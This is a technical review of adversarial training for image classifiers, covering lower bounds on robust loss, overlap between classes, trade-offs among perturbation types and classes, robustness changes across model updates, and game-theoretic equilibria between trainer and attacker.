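On Fashion-MNIST, conflicts between images account for most of the loss. Training on labels derived from the optimal probabilities further narrowed the gap between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss, to 0.419 against 0.401 at a budget of 5.0. A ResNet-50 in the appendix has a measured loss of 0.387 at that budget, which is below that minimum. The attack used to measure the loss probably missed the worst alterations, so the true gaps may be larger than reported.

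On CIFAR-10, conflicts in the sample account for almost none of the loss. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, to train a network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. Its loss on these images did not fall much below 0.6 at a budget where the lowest possible loss was close to zero. In the 2019 experiments with two CIFAR-10 classes, adversarial training stopped converging at budgets above 1.5, whereas the later paper found that conflicts begin to matter at a budget of about 4.0.

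A classifier can also fit its training images perfectly under attack and still fail on many new ones. At a budget of 1.0, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) trained a CIFAR-10 network to a worst-case loss of zero on its training images, but on test images the loss was around 1 and robust accuracy was just above 50%.

### The objection from separated classes

If the classes in real data never overlap at realistic budgets, conflicts of this kind can't be why repairs cause harm. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and support it with measurements. For each of four image collections, they found the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels, and between a test image and a training image with a different label. The collections include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet,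 which contains selected classes from a large collection of photographs.

| Data | Usual budget ε | Overlap needs a distance of at most 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

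They first excluded a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image from SVHN's 73,257 training examples, and three duplicate pairs and two noisy images from Restricted ImageNet. Among the remaining images, no two with different labels are close enough to overlap. The margin is smallest in SVHN, where the perturbation budget would still have to grow by half before the first conflict appeared.

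Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes always allow a perfect robust classifier. Their classifier measures the distance from its input to the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. If different classes are always more than 2ε apart, an input altered by at most ε is still within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so the classifier chooses correctly. They also built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of these collections, as evidence that neural networks can implement such classifiers. They conclude that the usual loss of accuracy in robust training comes from the training methods and isn't inherent in the data.

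The groups that compute lower bounds wouldn't dispute the measurements, since their own bounds are zero at the same budgets. But it is still unclear whether a few tens of thousands of images are enough to determine how far apart the classes really are.

### Overlap that a sample doesn't contain

The theorem depends on the distance between all possible images of one class and all possible images of another, but Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the data sets. They acknowledge this, and argue that even if the full classes do come close, the close images must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

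That answer is weaker than it looks. The measurements show that randomly chosen cat and dog images are very unlikely to be within 2ε of each other. But a cat image conflicts with the dog class if any possible dog image lies that close to it, and most possible dog images have never been photographed. Even if every cat image had such a neighbour, a sample of 50,000 images might contain no conflicting pair.

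In the 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial data from a known distribution, using two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes in 100 dimensions. The classes overlap even without an attacker, so the lowest possible loss on the full distribution is above zero at every budget. But in a finite sample, the points were so far apart that there were no conflicts at small budgets, and the lower bound was zero. The difference between these two values was small in two dimensions and grew with the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and the lower bound on the real images also rose when they used more samples.

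So if a sample contains conflicts, every classifier faces a trade-off in fitting it, but a sample without conflicts doesn't rule out a trade-off on new images. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that the full distributions do overlap, and that this overlap limits the robust accuracy anyone can certify.

Still, there is a common-sense reason to expect little overlap in photographs at the usual budgets. Two conflicting CIFAR-10 images could differ by at most 16/255 in any colour value, and people would nearly always give both the same label, except when the images are already ambiguous. If one image in a hundred conflicts with an image from another class, a two-class classifier can assign probability 1/2 to each class on those images and probability 1 to the true label on the rest, for a worst-case loss of at most 0.01 × ln 2, or about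 0.007. Conflicts would have to involve a large part of the data to explain the losses of trained CIFAR-10 networks.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) gives the exact lowest cross-entropy for any number of classes, both for attackers with a fixed budget and for attackers who are penalized more for larger changes. Earlier calculations for many classes mostly used the 0-1 loss, which is 1 − q, where q is the probability given to the true class. A lower bound on this loss is also valid for cross-entropy, because −ln q is never less than 1 − q, but it can be loose. For one A and one B it gives 0.5, while the exact value is 0.693, and for one A and two Bs it gives 0.333, while the exact value is 0.637. The paper's small experiments also produce tighter bounds for cross-entropy.

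Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the lowest possible loss on a sample relates to the lowest possible loss on the full distribution. They derive how the sample value fluctuates and how many samples a given precision requires. The results depend on the attacker's cost function changing smoothly with distance, whereas a fixed budget allows any change up to ε and none beyond it. They show why this matters with an example of three classes, each at a single point, that can all just reach a common point. Moving one class even slightly farther away removes it from the conflict, and if the classes are equally common, the lowest 0-1 loss drops from 2/3 to 1/3. An estimate from a sample can be badly wrong near such a threshold. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also proves a lower bound for every classifier, with separate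 parts for the limited data and for the attacker.

The ambiguous images matter most in the analysis by Ledda and colleagues. They assume unlimited data and study an input that belongs to class A with probability z and to class B otherwise. This input appears twice in a conflict graph, once with each label. The two copies are at distance zero, so they conflict even when the budget is zero, and the classes compete for every classifier unless z is exactly 0 or 1. How much they compete depends on z. The lowest possible loss is 0.693 for a handwritten character that is equally likely to be a 5 or an S, and 0.056 for a clear photograph with z = 0.99, provided no other input conflicts with the photograph.

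## Trade-offs between weaknesses in trained models

At the usual perturbation budgets, too few photographs conflict for the data alone to explain why trained networks remain vulnerable. Fixing one weakness could still worsen another if the network is too small or the attacker can choose among several kinds of alteration.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing separately trained networks, but the second premise is about changing the parameters of one network. Even if two networks have opposite strengths, it might be possible to improve either one without weakening it elsewhere.

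### Attacks of different types

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget changes many of the input's numbers slightly. An ℓ1 budget limits the total size of the changes, so the attacker can change a few numbers a lot. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that, for one simple kind of data, a classifier that resists one of these attacks is vulnerable to the other.

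"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" describes data in which classes A and B are equally common and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is usually +1 for A and −1 for B. Each weak feature is a number with independent noise, and its average is slightly above zero for A and equally far below zero for B. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak features with averages of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of their sum gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

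An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 lets the attacker shift every weak feature to the other class's average, but barely changes the strong feature. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. Spread over the weak features, the same budget would move their sum, which is typically 200, by only 2.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy when ℓ∞ attack shifts the weak features | Accuracy when ℓ1 attack flips the strong feature |
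|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 5% |
| Sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% |

Each row adds up to 100%, and the proof shows that every classifier has this problem. Take inputs whose strong feature looks like A and whose weak features look like B. They can be A inputs after the ℓ∞ attack or B inputs after the ℓ1 attack, and nothing distinguishes the two. If the classifier answers A on a share p of them, it is right on a share p of the A inputs and 1 − p of the B inputs. Let q be the share of A answers on the mirror-image inputs, whose strong feature looks like B and whose weak features look like A. Then

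accuracy under ℓ∞ = ½p + ½(1 − q)

accuracy under ℓ1 = ½q + ½(1 − p)

and the sum is 1 whatever p and q are. Stronger attacks within the same budgets can only reduce it. The average accuracy over the two attacks is therefore at most 50%, which a classifier that always answers A also achieves. This is a conflict that no classifier can avoid, although it disappears if the attacker has only one of the two budgets. Tramèr and Boneh say that real data are much more complicated than this.

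They then looked for the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8). The table gives the percentage accuracy on 1,000 test images. The last column counts only images the model classifies correctly under both attacks.

| Trained against | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
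| ℓ∞ | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| The worse of the two on each image | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The network trained against both attacks was 5.3 points less accurate under ℓ∞ and 3.7 points less accurate under ℓ1 than the specialised networks. Without this trade-off, the figure in the last column could have reached 66.2%.

The trade-off is real, but it accounts for little of the network's remaining weakness. Based on the last row, the network correctly classifies 4.6% of the images under only the ℓ∞ attack, 1.4% under only the ℓ1 attack, and about 33% under neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

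They also report that the networks trained against both attacks reached 100% accuracy in training, and conclude that robustness to several attacks widens the gap in performance between training images and new ones. If that figure is accuracy under attack, as their conclusion implies, the trade-off between the two kinds of robustness appeared only on test images.

On MNIST, part of the apparent robustness wasn't genuine. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3 learned to ignore brightness values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so this cancels nearly every change an ℓ∞ attack can make to them. It also makes the gradient zero at those pixels, so a gradient-based search can't tell how to change them. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2, the network's accuracy was 78.1% against projected gradient ascent but 14.0% against an attack that doesn't use gradients. Two networks trained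 against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together also learned to ignore low brightness values, and the better one resisted all the attacks on only 52.4% of images. Training loss can therefore fall because attacks have become harder to find, even though the weaknesses remain.

### What better training methods show

A gain against one attack does not always require a loss against another. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter beat an older method on every measure with a new one, multi steepest descent (MSD). The older MAX method, which Tramèr and Boneh used to train the network in the last row of their CIFAR-10 results, runs a separate search for each norm and trains on the most harmful result. AVG trains on the results of all the searches. MSD runs a single search, trying a move under every norm at each step and keeping the one that raises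 the loss most.

Maini and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet18, a medium-sized residual network. The perturbation budgets were 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. The results are again percentages.

| Method | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| MAX | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
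| AVG | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

MSD beats MAX in every column, although the difference on unaltered images is negligible. Both methods trained the same kind of network, so the MAX network had a better parameter setting available. It may still have been at a point where no small update helped, since Maini and colleagues attribute the weaker results of MAX and AVG to poor local minima. There is again a trade-off between MSD and AVG. MSD scores 5.5 points higher than AVG under ℓ∞, but 3.5 lower on unaltered images, 0.7 lower under ℓ2 and 1.0 lower under ℓ1.

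By 2026, MSD had become a baseline for newer methods. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a model that sends each input to some of several sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, it resisted all three attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1) on 18.23% of images, against 15.21% for MSD and 15.86% for a newer method called ERMC. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 39.65%, 35.84% and 37.52%. It was also more accurate than MSD and ERMC on unaltered images and under each attack separately. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, claims the best combined result on CIFAR-10 at two sets of attack budgets, one of which is 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

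These gains show that any limit lies beyond the best earlier result, not that there is no limit. In the earlier example with parameters θ and μ, lowering μ weakens both attacks. Once μ can go no lower, any further gain against one attack must make the model more vulnerable to the other. Someone who had seen only the first stage might conclude that this trade-off never occurs.

A gain that comes from a different architecture is also weaker evidence against the premise, because updating a network's parameters can't change its architecture. Tramèr and Boneh give an example from their experiments with ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a system could send images with these pixels to a network trained on rotations and all others to a network trained on ℓ∞ attacks. From their figures, its average accuracy over the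 two attacks would be about 77%, against 73.0% for the best single network they trained. They say the single network's failure to learn this rule might hint at a limitation of adversarial training. But the system contains two networks, so it doesn't prove that one could have done as well.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) calls the trade-off inherent and says that networks trained from scratch often struggle to resist many kinds of attack, so people commonly fine-tune an existing network instead.

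### Ignoring changes that matter

Adversarial training keeps the original label for every change within the attacker's budget, even when the budget is large enough to change the correct label. If an attacker turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, the classifier is still trained to answer 3, which is now wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this weakness excessive invariance, and call the more familiar weakness, where a harmless change alters the model's answer, excessive sensitivity. To measure invariance on MNIST, they took a test digit and searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They used this image to guide the alteration, and also made some alterations by hand. People then labelled the altered images,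 and an alteration counted as successful if at least about 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of images and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any alteration within a budget of 0.4. It agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the manually altered ones, about as often as a network that never changed its answer would have.

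More robust networks disagreed with people more often, and even networks trained for budgets below 0.1 did worse on these images than undefended networks. Reducing sensitivity therefore increased invariance. Whether this supports the premise depends on what counts as a vulnerability, which Ledda and colleagues leave open. The MNIST results are a clear case of a repair that exposes a new weakness if a vulnerability is any mistake that an attacker can exploit, but not if it is an alteration that raises the training loss, because the loss can keep falling while the network becomes too invariant.

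The results are also evidence about whether real classes overlap. Yang and colleagues found no two MNIST training images with different labels closer than 0.737 under the ℓ∞ norm. But when Tramèr and colleagues automatically altered images by at most 0.3 under the same norm, people saw a different digit in roughly a fifth of them. The classes therefore come much closer to each other than the training images suggest, at least if we include images that people can label but would probably never write.

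This trade-off matters less for photographs at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which is rarely enough to turn one object into another. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to appear in photographs too once networks can resist larger changes. In one of their ImageNet examples, an ℓ2 change of 19 is enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple.

### Gaps between classes

Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that the accuracy and robustness of a PreAct ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 varied widely between classes after adversarial training, but not after ordinary training. Robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes, according to earlier measurements cited in *GF-Score* (2026).

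*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) tried to reduce the gaps between classes by giving the weaker ones more weight in the loss, but this lowered overall accuracy or robustness. The paper found gaps across different data sets, architectures and training schedules, and attributed them partly to classes that share similar features.

In the earlier example with one A and two Bs, doubling the weight of the A raises its guaranteed probability from 1/3 to 1/2, which lowers its own loss but raises the average loss over the three inputs. More generally, if training has already minimized the average worst-case loss, no reweighting can lower it further. The harm from reweighting is what the premise predicts, but it is weak evidence for the premise, because badly chosen weights could also harm a network that was nowhere near its minimum.

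Later methods deliberately accept some of this trade-off. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes DAFA, which gives each class its own loss weight and attack budget so that similar classes can trade robustness with each other. Another method trains directly for the worst-protected class. *FERD* (2025) says that improving overall robustness "inevitably" produces large gaps between classes. Experiments on trained networks can't establish that the gaps are inevitable, though they have persisted through several years of attempts to remove them.

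### Network size

A network may also be too small to resist every attack at once. Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity on CIFAR-10 by comparing a residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider, using their usual ℓ∞ budget of 8.

| Measure | Smaller network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on altered training images | 1.11 | 0.0218 |
| Accuracy on unaltered test images | 79.4% | 87.3% |
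| Accuracy on test images under attack | 43.7% | 45.8% |

A loss of 1.11 corresponds to a probability of about 0.33 for the correct class, and a loss of 0.0218 to about 0.98. The wider network could therefore fit nearly all the altered training images together. Any trade-offs that held back the smaller network on those images came mostly from its size.

The training loss fell by a factor of about 50, but accuracy under attack on test images rose by only 2.1 points. The CIFAR-10 network that Bhagoji and colleagues trained had a similar gap between training and test images, a form of what later researchers call robust overfitting. A balance between repairs and new weaknesses in training can't be the main reason such networks fail on test images.

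Ledda and colleagues avoid this gap by assuming unlimited data, since the training images then represent the full distribution. Bringing a fixed-size network's loss close to zero would probably be much harder on unlimited data than on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so limited capacity could matter more in their setting than the wider network's training loss suggests.

### Counting repairs and breakages

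The most direct way to test the premise would be to update a trained robust network, attack it again, and count how many inputs became robust to the attack and how many became vulnerable. No published study seems to have done exactly this.

The closest study is *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the paper by Ledda and colleagues. Angioni and colleagues took seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, numbered M1 to M7 from least to most robust, to study what happens when a company replaces one with another. They attacked each model separately on 2,000 test images with a 50-step search and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They counted an image as newly broken if the attack failed on the old model but succeeded on the new one.

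The table gives four of the replacements, with figures as percentages of all images. The share repaired equals the share newly broken plus the fall in the error rate.

| Replacement | Errors before | Errors after | Newly broken | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4 by M5 | 40.90 | 40.65 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| M3 by M5 | 41.55 | 40.65 | 6.30 | 7.20 |
| M5 by M7 | 40.65 | 36.70 | 4.95 | 8.90 |
| M1 by M7 | 44.15 | 36.70 | 3.25 | 10.70 |

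Replacing M4 with M5 repaired 114 images and broke 109 others, a net gain of only five. Replacing M1 with M7 repaired more than three images for each one it broke. Each replacement with a more robust model broke roughly 2% to 6% of images.

Better average robustness nearly always came with some new weaknesses. This is less than the premise claims, because the repairs still outnumbered the breakages. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) found the same kind of breakage without adversarial attacks, on unaltered ImageNet photographs, when a new model replaced an old one. M4 and M5 are also separately trained models, so the differences between them include all the differences in their architectures and training methods.

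Angioni and colleagues also tried to prevent breakages by fine-tuning the new model with an extra penalty for losing robustness on images where the old model had it. Averaged over ten replacements, this reduced the share of newly broken images by only 0.18 points. It lowered the error rate on unaltered images by 1.62 points and raised the error rate under attack by 0.29 points.

In one case, fine-tuning M7 as a replacement for M5 reduced M7's errors from 10.31% to 8.30% on unaltered images and from 36.70% to 36.50% under attack. This is close to the direct test, since it updates one robust model and runs a new attack on it. M7 evidently had room to improve on unaltered images without a measurable loss of robustness. But the gain under attack amounts to four images, and the reported breakages are relative to M5, so they don't show which images M7 lost through fine-tuning.

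Two other experiments follow a single network through training but test it on old attacks. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) found that a network trained on progressively stronger attacks lost its resistance to weaker ones. Mixing weaker attacks back into each batch largely solved the problem. In a two-dimensional example, *MemLoss* (2025) shows a boundary between classes that fits the attacks from the current pass through the data but misclassifies some from the previous pass. In both cases, training against new attacks made the network vulnerable again to some old ones. The success of mixing suggests that at least some of this harm is avoidable, because a network trained on both sets of attacks could resist both.

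To test for these trade-offs directly, a researcher could take a network near the end of training and a fixed set of images. The researcher would attack every image as strongly as possible, record the loss, make one update and run the attack again from scratch. Besides counting the images that switch between correct and incorrect classification under attack, the researcher would need to measure the change in average worst-case loss, because an update can make an image much easier to attack without changing whether the classifier gets it right. Attacking the unchanged network twice would show how many images appear to switch only because the attack starts from random points.

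The test should cover updates of several sizes and directions, and it should report results for training and test images separately. A single update that lowered the average worst-case loss by clearly more than the noise would show that the network could still improve. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that it couldn't, since nobody can try every direction.

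## Which kind of equilibrium the training game has

A researcher can test for one kind of equilibrium by attacking the network again after every update, and for another by keeping the old attacks and checking whether the network could still do better against them. Ledda and colleagues don't say which kind of equilibrium they mean, although a classifier can be at the first kind when the second doesn't exist.

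In game theory, training is a game between two players. The trainer chooses the parameters θ, and the attacker chooses a plan δ, which assigns each input an alteration within the budget. L(θ, δ) is the resulting average loss. The game is zero-sum because the trainer tries to minimize this loss and the attacker tries to maximize it, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

### Why the order of moves matters

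In a min-max solution, the trainer moves first. The attacker sees θ and answers with the most harmful plan, so the trainer does best to pick the θ with the lowest worst-case loss. A Nash equilibrium has no order of moves. It is a pair (θ*, δ*) from which neither side gains by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed:

L(θ*, δ) ≤ L(θ*, δ*) ≤ L(θ, δ*) for every θ and every δ

The equilibrium is pure if each side settles on a single choice, and mixed if at least one side chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

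Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that adversarial training is a sequential game, whereas the Nash equilibrium comes from the study of simultaneous games. They illustrate the difference with the loss sin(θ + δ). The loss is always 1 if the attacker moves second, because the attacker can choose δ to bring the sum to π/2, and always −1 if the trainer moves second. No pure Nash equilibrium exists, because at least one player can always do better by shifting the sum.

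Moving second never hurts, whatever the loss function. For any θ′ and δ′,

min over θ of L(θ, δ′) ≤ L(θ′, δ′) ≤ max over δ of L(θ′, δ)

The left end doesn't depend on θ′ and the right end doesn't depend on δ′, so the inequality survives when the attacker picks the best δ′ and the trainer picks the best θ′:

max over δ of min over θ of L(θ, δ) ≤ min over θ of max over δ of L(θ, δ)

At a Nash equilibrium the two sides are equal, and θ* is also a min-max solution. But a min-max solution need not form an equilibrium with any single attack. In the two-attack example, darkening causes a loss of 2 − θ and brightening 1 + 2θ, so the min-max solution is θ = 1/3, with a loss of 5/3. If the attacker commits to darkening, the trainer's best response is θ = 1, where brightening would cause more loss. If the attacker commits to brightening, the best response is θ = 0, where darkening would cause more.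 In both cases the loss is only 1 unless the attacker switches, so no pure pair is stable. The equilibrium given earlier for this example is therefore mixed, with the attacker choosing at random.

The min-max solution best fits the wording of Ledda and colleagues. They say that an update wouldn't make the classifier more robust, and the classifier's robustness depends on the attacks it would face after the update.

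The existence of a min-max solution is also easier to guarantee. Jin and colleagues note that one always exists if the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. The threshold classifier whose worst-case loss kept falling as w grew has unbounded parameters. If the trainer caps w at 10, the worst-case loss reaches its minimum of 0.007 at the cap. The second premise is then true, but only because the cap prevents the trainer from increasing w further.

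### Local minimax points

Finding a min-max solution is intractable in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local version. A pair (θ*, δ*) is a local minimax point if no small change to δ* raises the loss at θ*, and no small change to θ* lowers the loss once the attacker has made the best small adjustment in reply. The second condition must hold however tightly the definition limits that adjustment.

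The function −θ² + 5θδ − δ² shows how a local minimax point can differ from a Nash equilibrium. The trainer chooses θ to lower the value, and the attacker chooses δ to raise it. At θ = δ = 0 the value is 0. If δ stays at 0, the trainer can lower the value to −0.01 by moving to θ = 0.1, so the point isn't even a local Nash equilibrium. But the attacker can respond with δ = 0.25, which raises the value to 0.0525. The trainer therefore does better by keeping θ at 0, which makes the point a local minimax point.

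Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that, under mild conditions, local Nash equilibria form a special category of local minimax points. Jin and colleagues prove that local minimax points, unlike min-max solutions, can fail to exist even when both players choose from bounded sets.

The definition also restricts the attacker more than training does, since it rules out switching to a distant attack. For example, Jin and colleagues' function 0.2θδ − cos δ has its min-max solution at θ = 0, where the worst attacks are δ = π and δ = −π. If the attacker stayed near δ = π, the trainer could reduce the loss by lowering θ, at a rate of 0.2π, or about 0.63. But the attacker can switch to −π, where lowering θ increases the loss. So θ = 0 minimizes the worst-case loss, although it does not form a local minimax point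 with either attack.

A local minimum of the worst-case loss, the local concept from optimisation theory, fits the second premise better. It considers only small changes by the trainer but allows the attacker to use the whole perturbation budget.

### An equilibrium that depends on the permitted classifiers

A mixed equilibrium can involve a random classifier as well as a random attack. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with three points on a line. Half of the inputs are in class A and lie at 0. The other half are in class B, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. The trainer has two classifiers. The left classifier answers B only below −1/2, and the right classifier answers B only above 1/2.

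Without an attack, each classifier misclassifies one group of B inputs, so its error rate is 1/4. An attacker can make either classifier wrong on every input by moving all the B inputs to 0, where both classifiers answer A, and moving the A inputs to whichever side that classifier labels B.

The trainer can do better by tossing a coin for each input after the attacker has committed to an alteration. The system still misclassifies every B input, but it now misclassifies an A input moved to either side only half the time, so the error rate falls to 3/4. The table gives the error rate for each way of moving the A inputs, with all the B inputs at 0.

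| Attacker moves A to | Left classifier | Right classifier | Even mixture | Always answer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| −1 or 1, at random | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

With only the two original classifiers, both players need to randomise. If the attacker always sent A to the right, the trainer would switch to the left classifier and cut the error rate to 1/2. When both toss fair coins, the error rate is 3/4 and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

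The last column changes this by adding a classifier that always answers A, which gets half the inputs right under any attack. No classifier can do better if the attacker moves every input to 0, because the classes are equally common there. This attack and the constant classifier therefore form a pure Nash equilibrium, with an error rate of 1/2. Randomisation was useful only because the trainer had such a narrow choice of classifiers.

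A simple addition would have fixed this. Meunier and colleagues' two classifiers compute the scores −x − 1/2 and x − 1/2, and answer B when the score is positive. The average of the scores is −1/2 everywhere, which gives the constant classifier, so in this example averaging the scores works better than choosing between the classifiers at random. Anyone who claims that a network is at equilibrium has to specify which other networks the trainer could have chosen, and whether mixtures count.

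### Existence theorems for random and deterministic classifiers

Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of moves does not matter when both players can randomise. The trainer chooses a probability distribution over parameter settings, and the attacker can randomise among several alterations of each input. The proof assumes that the loss is non-negative, bounded, and free of certain sudden jumps as the input varies. The lowest worst-case loss for a random classifier then equals the highest loss that an attacker can guarantee by moving first. They call this the absence of a duality gap.

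The players can therefore get as close to a mixed equilibrium as they like. An exact equilibrium requires an optimal mixture, which is guaranteed to exist if there are finitely many classifiers, or if the parameter set is closed and bounded and the loss doesn't jump unfavourably as the parameters change.

The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded, so it doesn't cover ordinary cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. A trainer could meet this assumption by keeping the predicted probability of the true class at or above 0.001, which would cap the loss at about 6.9. Meunier and colleagues mainly care about the 0-1 error, which is already bounded.

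Random classifiers are less necessary with cross-entropy loss. Suppose one classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Choosing between them at random gives an average loss of 1.20, while using the averaged probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Averaging the probabilities never gives a higher loss than choosing at random for any alteration of the input, so its worst-case loss is never higher either. A trainer who may use any function can always use the average, but one limited to a single network architecture may not be able to, since averaging two networks' outputs generally isn't the same as averaging their parameters.

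*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) proves that neither player benefits from moving second when there are two classes and the trainer can choose any measurable function. The theorem applies to surrogate losses, which are smoother stand-ins for the error rate, such as cross-entropy. The loss must be non-negative, never rise as the score for the correct class rises, approach zero as that score grows, and satisfy a mild continuity condition, but it need not be bounded or convex. Two-class cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−s)) for a correct-class score s, meets all of these conditions.

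They also prove that both players have optimal choices, and that every optimal classifier forms an equilibrium with every optimal attack. The classifier at such an equilibrium is the best ordinary classifier for the altered data. The earlier example with one A and two Bs, where the attacker splits the A between two meeting points, is a small instance of this.

This is the best theoretical support for the second premise. In an idealised game with two classes and an unlimited classifier, cross-entropy has a full Nash equilibrium. The theorem also covers the case in which w grows forever, because Frank and Niles-Weed allow infinite scores, so the loss can reach zero. But no finite network outputs an infinite score, and the theorem does not guarantee that a given architecture contains an optimal classifier or that gradient steps find one.

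### Why other results seem to disagree

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, prove that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium when the classifiers are deterministic and the attacker is penalized for attacking. The penalty depends on either the share of inputs the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them. Because of this penalty, the attacker moves an input only when doing so can change the classifier's answer.

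The region that the classifier labels A includes a strip from which the attacker can push inputs across the decision boundary. The attacker pushes all the A inputs out of this strip, so any inputs left there belong to B. The classifier's best reply is to label the strip B. The old attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker changes it and the classifier responds again.

Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can exist if the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. In their example, two classes have bell-shaped distributions on a line, and the attacker pushes every input towards the boundary, including inputs that can't reach it. Both distributions shift inwards, the midpoint remains the best boundary, and neither side has a reason to change. They consider such an attacker unrealistic, but standard adversarial training assumes this attacker, since it doesn't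 penalize alterations within the budget. Their theorem therefore doesn't contradict the one by Frank and Niles-Weed. In a later paper, *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed extend the no-gap result to the two-class error rate without a penalty, and show that a single deterministic function attains the optimum.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, because there is always a new best attack after training. This agrees with the first premise but does not settle the second, since the two-attack example also has no pure equilibrium and still has a best θ.

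They use a small drawing to show that fixing some weaknesses can create others. In it, the attacker can change the classifier's answer on 8 points. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents 5 of these attacks but makes 4 new ones possible, leaving 7. Ledda and colleagues describe the same pattern, but here there is a net gain. Choosing at random between the old classifier and one trained against the attack on it lowers the average number of successful attacks to 6.5, because two of the old attacks always succeed, while six old attacks and three new ones succeed half the time.

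Pinot and colleagues prove that, with the penalty on attacks, for any deterministic classifier there is a random mixture of this kind that does better. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, their mixture of two networks reached 55% accuracy under a 100-step attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. On unaltered images, the mixture's accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for ordinary adversarial training.

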